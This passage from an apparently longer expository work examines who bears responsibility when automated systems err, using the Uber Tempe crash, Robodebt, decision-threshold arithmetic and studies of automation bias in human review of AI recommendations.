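Organisations under pressure to name someone responsible often choose the person closest to the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

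The fatal Uber crash of March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, is a well-known example. The safety driver could brake or take the wheel, but could not otherwise influence how the car drove. According to Chiodo and colleagues, Uber expected her to keep her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake. She could not rest them there, because touching the controls would have turned off the self-driving mode.

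The pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, was crossing the road away from a crossing, and the car's software had no way to classify someone doing that. It first predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact but gave its warning much later, and the driver took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left.

Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. Chiodo and colleagues write that the law failed to hold the company accountable in any way. This slightly overstates the case, because Uber reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

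The driver was probably partly to blame. She knew her job was to watch the road and was looking down instead, so she met both conditions for blame to some degree. Uber met them to a greater degree, because it designed her job and chose when the car would issue a warning. Chiodo and colleagues identify failures of the machine, the workflow, the interface between the driver and the car, and the driver herself, so only one of the four kinds was hers. They also identify a failure of the law in what happened afterwards.

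A caseworker can be in a similar position without any emergency. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a work on running AI systems that write software, suggests checking whether the person had the authority to halt the action, access to the relevant information, tools to change the outcome, and time to intervene. If any of these was missing, responsibility has been assigned by "proximity rather than control". For example, a caseworker may have the authority to reject any recommendation but no access to the bank records behind it. The office should either show her the records or move the responsibility to someone who can see them.

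Organisations have a reason not to make this change, because they can blame a named caseworker when something goes wrong. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word for language that makes a system look safer by mentioning a human in the loop. They cite Ben Green, who argues that policies requiring human oversight let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. *Humanwashing* is an argument about language, so it does not establish how often agencies do this deliberately. But a crumple zone does not require bad intentions. A manager who sincerely wants to protect claimants could add an approval step and still leave her staff to take the blame for errors they cannot detect.

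### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask what kind of control would make it fair to hold someone responsible. They begin with "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners and governments were using in debates about autonomous weapons without agreeing on what it meant. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, because a person whose task is to press a button whenever a light comes on may have no real influence. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing.

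Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. The test is what would happen if those reasons or facts were different. For the benefits office, it would include two statements:

- If this claimant still qualified, the office would not stop the payment.
- If this claimant no longer qualified, the office would stop it.

Both statements have to hold across a wide range of circumstances, though not with perfect reliability. A high score on past cases does not prove that they do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It would therefore have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Benefits software could make a similar mistake by treating a change of address as a sign that someone has found work. It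 might do well for a year, then flag a whole street of people whose landlord had evicted them.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how a weapon could fail this condition even if nobody has bad intentions. The programmers know its limits but assume the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so no one person meets both requirements.

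Suppose a caseworker approves everything. A claimant sends her a letter proving that his job has ended, and she approves stopping his payments anyway. His letter could not have changed the outcome, so if nobody else could have taken it into account, the office fails to track a reason that matters. The office may still track other people's reasons. If the managers decided to protect families with young children, they could change the software so that those families kept their payments. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this, because the relevant reasons can belong to designers, managers or legislators as well as to the system's operator.

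The caseworker probably fails the tracing condition too, if she has no idea how often the software is wrong or thinks of the decisions as the computer's. But a manager who has studied the test results and accepts that claimants may blame him for the errors could satisfy it, and responsibility would then trace back to him. If the software also tracks the reasons that matter, the office could have meaningful human control even though its caseworker adds nothing. Its public statement that a caseworker decides every case would still be misleading.

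The caseworker still bears some responsibility. Van den Hoven argues that operators have a duty to check whether a system allows them to do what they ought to do, much as a pilot should check an aircraft before taking off. Designers must not make that check unduly difficult. If the caseworker realises she cannot judge the files properly, she should tell her manager. If the manager ignores her, most of the blame for later mistakes moves to the manager.

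An office could look for such problems by asking its staff. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes research that applied tracking and tracing through interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features. For AI agents, it suggests asking people when they think human approval is required, and treats inconsistent answers as evidence that they have different ideas about who is responsible. At the benefits office, the developer might believe that caseworkers check every bank record, while the caseworkers believe that the software has already done so. Interviews would reveal the misunderstanding before a claimant lost any money.

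### Objections to meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a decision can meet both conditions and still be wrong. In their example, a commander uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon does what she wants and she understands it, so it is under meaningful human control. The conditions are good at showing who is to blame, and here it is clearly the commander.

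The philosopher Linda Eggert is more critical of the popular idea of meaningful human control. Wilson and colleagues report that she identifies problems with compliance, dignity and responsibility when the idea is applied to lethal weapons, and they see the same problems in healthcare, finance and transport. All three could also arise in the benefits office. A manager in full control of the software could still break the law on benefits. Claimants could still feel that the office treats them as numbers, and the manager's control would not ensure that she took the blame rather than the caseworker. Control is therefore a poor substitute for checking compliance, dignity and responsibility directly.

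Kozlovski objects that tracking seems to assume that once a system has weighed all the relevant reasons, they will point to one best action, when often they do not. Someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may find that neither is better, yet it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination". A system that gives each reason a numerical weight will still pick an option, but only by assuming a common unit that may not exist.

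This also complicates tracing. Suppose an AI system recommends giving a donated organ to patient A rather than patient B, and there are good reasons for either choice. The system could explain that A is younger, but this would not show the doctor why age should outweigh the reasons for choosing B. She may follow the recommendation without being able to justify it. Kozlovski thinks a simple explanation may still be enough to rule out clearly bad reasons, such as a patient's race, but it does not make the choice the doctor's own.

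He suggests that systems could detect such cases and pass them to a person, although this would make them less useful if the cases were common. The person would also lack a decisive reason, but according to the philosopher Ruth Chang, whom Kozlovski discusses, people in this position can commit themselves to one option and so give themselves a reason to prefer it. If she is right, there is a case for human authority even when people are no more accurate than the systems. For example, when a claimant has misread a confusing form and already spent the money, an official may have to commit to a decision on whether to ask for it back and then defend that decision as her own, which she can only do if she actually made it.

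### How the type of loop affects responsibility

Chiodo and colleagues' three arrangements, which differ in how much a person's answers can change the output, also have different consequences for responsibility.

In trivial monitoring, the person's contribution is easy to identify afterwards because the log records that she did not halt the program. She is therefore an obvious person to blame, although she had no influence over how the program reached its result. Chiodo and colleagues warn that people in this position are especially prone to fatigue and automation bias, and may lack the courage or perceived authority to intervene.

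In an endpoint action, the person's single answer becomes the output, so the result is easy to connect to her. But she may have to base her choice on a score she cannot interpret, and nobody else checks her answer.

In an involved interaction, the program might ask a caseworker to confirm who owns a bank account, decide whether a payment counts as income, and say whether the claimant had a good reason for reporting it late. These questions give her some insight into what the program is doing and more chances to correct it, but they also make her influence harder to separate from the program's. If the claimant's benefits wrongly stop, the mistake may lie in one of her answers, in how the program used it, or in a combination of the two.

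Chiodo and colleagues conclude that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it. The arrangements that make one easiest make the other hardest. The argument rests on the structure of the arrangements, not on studies of real disputes. It is convincing if assigning responsibility means identifying whose action produced the result. It is less convincing for moral responsibility, because a log that clearly shows who pressed the button contains little evidence of what she knew. A caseworker who has answered several informative questions may be harder to single out, but she is in a better position to meet the knowledge condition.

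Good records could also reduce the problem, at least for some systems. The office could rerun a disputed case with one of the caseworker's answers changed and see whether the payment still stopped. This would not always settle the matter, because the result can depend on a combination of answers. Even 12 yes-or-no questions have 4,096 possible sets of answers.

The formal categories also leave out what a person can realistically do. Chiodo and colleagues note that a route planner could ask a driver 20 yes-or-no questions, or could list every possible combination of answers and let the driver pick one. The driver has the same choice in theory, but the list would have more than a million entries, and it would be unfair to blame someone for missing the best one.

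For all three arrangements, they oppose placing the whole liability on the person in the loop, unless that person was malicious or seriously negligent. Even then, they hold designers responsible for building in safeguards against such behaviour. Where nobody can tell which contribution caused the harm, they suggest that courts could learn from British asbestos cases, in which workers had developed a deadly cancer after exposure at several workplaces. The courts divided liability between employers according to each one's share of the exposure, without requiring proof of whose asbestos had caused the disease. Courts taking a similar approach to a wrongful stop would consider how much each party had added to the risk, so a developer that supplied misleading test results could owe the claimant more than the office whose caseworker signed the letter.

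## How goals and thresholds decide cases in advance

Managers at the benefits office settle much of what will happen to a case before a caseworker opens the file, by choosing what the software predicts, how the office measures success, and where to set the threshold.

The software could predict which claimants no longer qualify, or which ones are committing fraud. Someone who took extra shifts in March and forgot to report them until May may no longer qualify but not have committed fraud. If the managers choose to predict fraud, the office has to train the software on its records of past cases, which contain only the frauds that investigators found. If the investigators mostly checked single parents, the software will probably give single parents higher fraud scores.

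The measure of success also affects who loses money. If the office judges the software by how much it saves, a wrongly stopped payment counts as a saving unless the claimant appeals. The results would look better if the office made appeals harder. To count correct decisions instead, the office would have to check a sample of the stops that nobody appealed.

### The threshold rule

Suppose the managers choose fraud, and the score is a true probability, so that about 70 of every 100 files scoring 0.7 involve fraud. The office can make two kinds of mistake. It can stop a payment to someone who has done nothing wrong, at a cost of C1, or it can keep paying someone who is committing fraud, at a cost of C2. If p is the probability of fraud:

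- stopping the payment has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1
- continuing the payment has an expected cost of p × C2.

Stopping is better when (1 − p) × C1 is less than p × C2. Adding p × C1 to both sides shows that this happens when C1 is less than p × (C1 + C2). The office should therefore stop the payment when:

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If the managers think a wrongful stop is nine times as bad as a missed fraud, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. If they think the two are equally bad, it is 0.5.

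Suppose the office uses the lower threshold, and 600 of its 10,000 monthly recommendations score between 0.5 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.7. Stopping those 600 payments catches 420 frauds and wrongly takes the income of 180 people. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the weights given to catching a fraud and to wrongly stopping a payment.

| Weight of a wrongful stop | Weight of a missed fraud | Gain from 420 frauds caught | Cost of 180 wrongful stops | Net result |
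|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 420 | 1,620 | Loss of 1,200 |
| 1 | 1 | 420 | 180 | Gain of 240 |

The software's accuracy and the claimants are the same in both rows. A more accurate system would leave fewer files in the middle, but the managers would still have to decide what to do with them.

The calculation also works in reverse. A threshold of 0.8 implies that a wrongful stop is four times as bad as a missed fraud, because 0.8 is four times 0.2. If the developer set the threshold at 0.5 and nobody changed it, the office has treated the two mistakes as equally bad, even if no manager would defend that view.

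In practice, the rule depends on accurate scores. If only 70 in 100 of the files scoring 0.9 involve fraud, the office makes three times as many wrongful stops at that score as its managers think they have accepted. A single value for C1 also doesn't account for the greater harm a missed payment does to someone with no savings. And the office often has a third option, such as asking for a bank statement, which may do less harm than either mistake.

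### Who may choose the weights

Setting the weights means judging, on grounds of fairness and public money, how many frauds the office should tolerate to spare one person from wrongly losing a payment. Tests can estimate how many people would wrongly lose a payment, and a survey could find out how many of them then missed their rent, but no statistician can discover that the right weights are 9 and 1.

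The developer's engineers have no authority to make that judgment. The managers may have it, but they also have a reason to set C1 too low, because claimants bear most of the harm from a wrongful stop, while a missed fraud comes out of the office's budget. A minister or a parliament has a better claim to choose the weights, because voters can vote them out.

Sometimes the law has already limited the choice. If a benefit depends on what someone actually earned, managers may not replace that test with an estimate just because the estimate saves money. The Australian government made that substitution for several years.

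### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government began using an automated rule to claim money back from people who had received welfare payments. The scheme became known as Robodebt. The rule was simple arithmetic and involved no AI. A public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), investigated the scheme, and the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023) reprinted the inquiry's overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*.

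The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, compared the income people had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, the person had to go online and explain why. If they did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period, often a whole year. When the average was higher than the person could earn without losing benefit, the system recorded an overpayment and issued a demand for repayment.

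The law, however, based each payment on what a person actually earned in that fortnight. If a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops working and claims benefits for the other half, her employer reports $13,000 for the year. The system divides this by 26 and treats her as having earned $500 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If her benefit starts to fall once she earns $300, she appears to owe money for those 13 fortnights, although she reported her income correctly. An expert who wrote a report for the inquiry points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging suits students particularly badly, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

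Human Services had compared these records for years, but a mismatch used to be only the start of an investigation. Each year, staff picked the 20,000 or so files with the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer checked each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to provide more detailed payment records. Under Robodebt the department planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, most of them with no officer involved.

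The government expected the wider budget package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mainly through this measure, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. According to the Commission's overview, officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. People had to disprove debts from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department also added a 10% penalty to debts, though it had no evidence that the person had failed to report anything.

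The outcome for people who did not reply mattered because, in the 2015 pilots, about 60% of people did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them. Some had moved house since they last claimed. By late January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

The department measured success in a way that hid the problem. It announced that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and it denied that the other 20% were errors. But debts calculated by averaging counted towards the 80%, even when the person had never seen the letter, so the figure did not show that people owed the money.

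### The warnings and the harm

Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) includes the following warnings, some from the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law and policy.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | A Social Services lawyer advised that averaged debts might not be consistent with the law. | Human Services continued to develop the proposal. |
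| 2014 | Human Services found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts its staff calculated by hand. | Human Services continued to develop the proposal. |
| January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, emailed the head of Human Services about her concerns. | The head of the department did not engage with them. |
| March 2017 | A tribunal decided that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. | Human Services neither appealed nor stopped averaging. |
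| August 2018 | An outside law firm sent Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful. | Officials never had the advice finalised or acted on it. |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence. | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November. |

The 95% figure shows that averaging rarely produced the right amount. It does not mean that 95% of people owed nothing, because some of the differences may have been small.

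The ministers who approved the scheme did not all see the warnings. On 20 February 2015 the Social Services Minister, Scott Morrison, signed a brief noting that the plan would need a change in the law. By early March, officials had prepared a Cabinet proposal in which they did not mention averaging, said the law could stay as it was, and promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". Two years later the two departments misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. He reported that the system raised accurate debts, and ministers cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

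The mothers of two young men who had died by suicide gave evidence to the inquiry about what the scheme had done to their sons. The Commission was confident that there had been other such deaths. The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The scheme also failed to achieve its financial goal. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, the scheme cost government agencies $971 million, and nobody knows whether the genuine overpayments they recovered covered the cost of collecting them.

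### Who answered for Robodebt

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. Its reasons, quoted in IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*, included that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not impose a penalty. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* recounts that a former High Court judge then reconsidered the referrals and the NACC held private hearings.

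In findings published on 11 March, NACC (2026) concluded that two of the six people had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four had not. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names the two as Mark Withnell, who misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson, who misled the Ombudsman. The NACC referred neither for prosecution because key admissions they made to its investigators are inadmissible in a criminal court.

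The Royal Commission found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask an obvious question. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) said the NACC had cleared him of misleading Cabinet. The NACC was deciding whether particular people had acted corruptly, a narrower question than whether a minister should have known what he was proposing.

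Both findings of corruption concerned what officials told other officials, not the decision to treat an average as proof of a debt. A sincere official could have made that decision. An organisation that wants someone to answer for a rule like this has to name that person before it uses the rule.

### Putting a name to the choice

At the benefits office, this could start with a written justification of the weights that states what the software predicts, why the managers weighted a wrongful stop at 9, and how many people they expect to lose a payment wrongly each month. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme similarly recommended that agencies record the assumptions and data behind their savings estimates so that the finance department could test them. A benefits office would also need to record the expected harm to claimants, because an estimate of savings can be correct even if the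 office takes the money from the wrong people.

Someone of a set rank would then sign the justification. The director is a better choice than the project manager because she can refuse to use the software and may have to answer for its mistakes. But a minister's signature did not protect anyone from Robodebt. Morrison signed a brief that warned of a legal problem, and Cabinet then approved a different document without the warning. The director should therefore sign the rule itself, with a worked example and any legal advice attached. The Commission likewise recommended that Cabinet proposals include legal advice on whether the law needs to change.

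The office could also publish the justification. The Commission wanted agencies to make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The office could publish its weights and error rates without listing every warning sign, since a full list might help people avoid detection.

Robodebt provides some evidence that publishing a rule can help outsiders find what is wrong with it, but that they also need a way to force a change. The department found it easier to ignore tribunal decisions because the tribunal did not publish them. After heavy press criticism, the department suspended averaging from February to August 2017 for people who had not responded or had not finished their reviews. It then resumed averaging and used it in roughly 52% to 66% of debts over the next three financial years. An article by a former tribunal member, Terry Carney, helped prompt Social Services to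 seek outside legal advice in 2018, but officials left that advice in draft. The government changed its position only after two people took it to court.

The director's approval should lapse when the system or its use changes, for example when the developer updates the software, the office applies it to new groups of claimants, or the number of recommendations rises sharply. The office would then have to justify the threshold again. But re-approval is worth little without results to examine. The Australian government twice extended Robodebt to further years and put the online system into full use without properly evaluating the pilot. Officials drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department, then decided not to send it.

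These measures address mistakes that are hard to catch by reviewing cases, because a caseworker who applies the office's goal correctly will repeat any error in it. Similar questions arise when a military commander sets a weapon's limits before launch.

The evidence that such measures work is thin. The Commission based its recommendations on one failure and did not compare agencies that had these rules with agencies that lacked them. The NACC says the government has since carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman, and that these changes should be enough to prevent the same corrupt conduct. That is a prediction about officials misleading each other, and it does not show that a department would now choose a fairer threshold.

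Australia has been slower to regulate the automated decisions themselves. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, says that the Attorney-General's Department finished consulting on a legal framework in January 2025 but has not said when it will publish a draft. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026, according to *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on the legislation-tracking site OPAX. The bill would require agencies to tell people when a system has made a decision about them, explain the grounds and let them ask for a review.

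Tin Tức also reports that the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research group, has warned about a tool that sets how much home care older Australians receive. The group says the tool often underestimates what people need, and assessors are not allowed to correct its results. Even if an assessor sees that a woman cannot wash without help, whoever set the tool's rules has already decided how much help she will get.

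## What happens when people review a machine's recommendation

The Australian assessors are not allowed to correct the home-care tool, so they cannot protect anyone from its mistakes. A caseworker in the benefits office can reject any recommendation, so she can prevent claimants from wrongly losing their income, but she can also reject recommendations that were right. Whether her review helps depends on how often she does each, and the way the office sets up her work affects both.

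Suppose a reviewer opens a file and sees a red box recommending that the office stop a claimant's payments. The claimant's bank records are two screens further on. She can approve the stop with one click, but to reject it she has to write a paragraph and wait for her supervisor to agree. If she wrongly approves a stop, the claimant may appeal, but an appeals officer handles the case and nobody tells the reviewer the result. If she wrongly rejects one, a fraud continues and probably nobody finds out. The office has chosen what she sees and in what order, how much work a rejection takes, and what she learns afterwards, and most of those choices push her towards approving.

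### Errors that review removes and errors it adds

Let e be the software's error rate, c the share of its errors that the caseworker catches, and o the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. After her review, the error rate is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

The part before the plus sign counts the software's errors that she misses, and the part after it counts the new errors she makes.

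Suppose the software recommends stopping 10,000 payments for fraud, and 5% of the recommendations are wrong. The caseworker overturns 40% of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones. The review then corrects 200 errors but introduces 380 new ones, because there are 19 times as many right recommendations as wrong ones.

| | Software alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful stops | 500 | 300 |
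| Frauds missed among the flagged files | 0 | 380 |
| Total errors | 500 | 680 |
| Cost, with a wrongful stop weighted 9 and a missed fraud 1 | 4,500 | 3,080 |

The caseworker has made the office less accurate, but by the managers' own weights she has cut the harm by almost a third. Because of her review, 200 people keep an income they were entitled to, while the public pays for 380 frauds that the software had found. Whether review helps therefore depends on how much weight each kind of error gets. A manager who judged the caseworker by the total error rate would remove her and leave claimants worse off.

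Review lowers the total number of errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)o, that is, if c/o is greater than (1 − e)/e. When the software is wrong 5% of the time, the caseworker has to be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. In the example she is only 10 times as likely. If a wrongful stop is weighted at 9, she needs to be just over twice as likely, and she is well above that threshold.

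Better software makes the caseworker's review harder to justify. If the error rate fell to 1% and she worked exactly as before, she would catch 40 of the 100 wrongful stops but miss 396 frauds, and her review would raise the weighted cost from 900 to 936. A review step that protects claimants this year could therefore do more harm than good after a software update.

Managers cannot find this out from the number of recommendations she rejects. In the original example she rejects 580, of which 200 were wrong. Another caseworker might also reject 580 but catch all 500 wrongful stops and overturn only 80 correct recommendations. To tell the two apart, someone would have to independently recheck a sample of files, including some where each caseworker agreed with the software.

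### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine too readily, lowers the share of errors that a reviewer catches. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice, as when a caseworker approves stopping a claimant's benefits despite a letter proving that the claimant still qualifies. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning. For example, the caseworker might not notice that a file mixes up two people with the same name, because the software usually flags such mix-ups but missed this one.

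In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a paper on the advice that language models give, they attributed over-reliance to how people allocate limited attention. If they are right, carelessness is only part of the problem. A caseworker who trusts software that is right 95% of the time saves effort and usually gets the right answer, so telling her to concentrate may not help much.

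Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examined incidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences, and concluded that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into obvious errors. Case studies of accidents cannot show how often this happens, because they leave out the occasions when an operator corrected the machine.

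Experiments give mixed evidence on how common automation bias is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. In five of the nine, online workers, who often rush, answered questions in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own job. This is mildly reassuring about caseworkers, if their job gives them a reason to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result.

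People can also trust a machine too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Reviewers then overturn a larger share of its correct outputs. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

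### People and machines, alone and together

An office deciding whether to keep its caseworkers needs to compare the people alone, the software alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured all three. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision, as the caseworker does.

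The researchers measured the differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary within a group. A g of 0.5 is conventionally considered medium-sized. People working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the review for generative AI, which includes language models. They drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review, and found the same pattern.

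| | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the experiments | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

The margins of error on the last row overlap, so the figures do not show that the problem has grown. But they make it harder to argue that only older, less capable AI had this problem.

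The relevant row of the table depends on why a person is involved in the decision. If the only aim is the best measured result, the last row is the relevant one, because the office could use the software alone. If the law or a moral reason requires a person to decide, the office cannot use the software alone, so the comparison with unaided people is more useful. People usually do better with an AI system than without one.

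The averages combine tasks with very different results. The 2024 review describes an experiment that used the same design, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI system for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and people using the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. The participants could barely tell real hotel reviews from fake ones, so they had no sound basis for overruling the AI on that task.

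In the 2024 review, a person and an AI working together did better than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). The benefit found when the person was stronger did not clearly reappear in the 2026 update, where people gained a lot from generative AI when it was better than they were, but not when they were better than it. If that holds, the best caseworkers may have the least to gain from seeing the software's recommendation.

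The update has weaknesses. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. It includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so the models in them are older than those on sale now. Only 54 of its 451 experiments tested the AI alone. The rest can show that a tool helps its users, but not whether users with the tool do better than the tool alone.

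### Radiologists and a second opinion

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, revised from a 2023 paper), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues hired 227 professional radiologists to assess real past patients from their chest X-rays. Each radiologist saw some patients' X-rays alone, some with an AI's estimate of how likely a disease was, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. Because many lung conditions have no definitive test, the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined view of five experienced chest specialists.

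The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its estimates moved their answers closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved their accuracy, bringing their answers about 4% closer to the specialists' view.

The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a disease a very low probability, and got worse when it gave an intermediate one. The AI's estimates also helped radiologists who were uncertain on their own, but worsened the judgements of those who were confident on their own that the patient was healthy.

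Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own view, which is the reverse of automation bias. They also treated the two assessments as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

To see why the second mistake matters, suppose one in five benefits claimants with a certain kind of file is committing fraud, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 4. A second bank account multiplies those odds by four, making them 1 to 1. The caseworker notices the account and puts the chance of fraud at 50%. The software then flags the file because of the same account, and she multiplies the odds by four again. Her estimate rises to 80%, although she has learned nothing new.

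This experiment used an image classifier from 2019 that gave a probability without reasons. A language model might make the overlap easier to see by listing the evidence it had used, or harder to see by describing the same bank account in different words.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If people rely on a machine because it is usually right, a better machine might make them less careful. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 job applications and decided which applicants were good enough at maths to interview. He could check their answers because the applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills. Each recruiter had either no AI or one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. He told those with an AI roughly how accurate it was.

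He expected the better AI to produce worse decisions because recruiters would have less reason to check its recommendations. In his model, a correct decision is worth 1 and a proper check subtracts C. A recruiter checks only if the chance of being wrong without a check is at least C. If C is 0.2 and the AI is wrong 25% of the time, she checks everything and gets everything right, because the model assumes that checking always works. If the AI's error rate falls to 15%, she stops checking and gets only 85% right.

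Recruiters behaved somewhat like this. Those with the weaker AI followed its advice much less often and spent about 30 seconds on each application, compared with about 19 seconds for those with the better AI. The effect on their decisions is less clear.

| AI that recruiters used | Followed its advice | Correct interview decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Right about 75% of the time | 53% | 75.4% |
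| Right about 85% of the time | 74% | 74.4% |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% |

The one-point gap between the weaker and the better AI could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's main finding, that recruiters did worse with the better AI, is based on a different measure, a ten-point scale that also accounted for their confidence. The difference on that scale is of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

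In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) draws nearly the opposite lesson, that the recruiters were too vigilant. An office that followed all of the better AI's recommendations would have been right about 85% of the time, and the recruiters' changes lowered that to about 74%. He also points out that the instructions described the two systems in different words as well as different numbers. Recruiters read that the better AI had performed "very well" and made only "a few mistakes". This wording may have made them relax, in which case an office could fix the problem by describing the AI more cautiously.

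The formula supports Collins on this task. If the better AI was wrong 15% of the time, these results imply that recruiters caught roughly half of its errors but overturned about a fifth of its correct recommendations. The same arithmetic implies that recruiters caught about 95% of the weaker AI's errors, which is hard to believe, so the estimates are rough. The results for the perfect AI are easier to interpret, because every change to its advice was a mistake. Recruiters who had read that it was right more than 99% of the time still rejected about 15% of its recommendations.

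This is consistent with the idea that better AI makes people less careful, but it shows that extra care helps little when people are bad at the task. The recruiters were right only 72% of the time unaided, while Dell'Acqua's model assumes that anyone who makes an effort gets the answer right. That assumption may fit a caseworker with the bank records in front of her much better than a recruiter guessing someone's mathematical ability from a CV.

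### Advice about military targets

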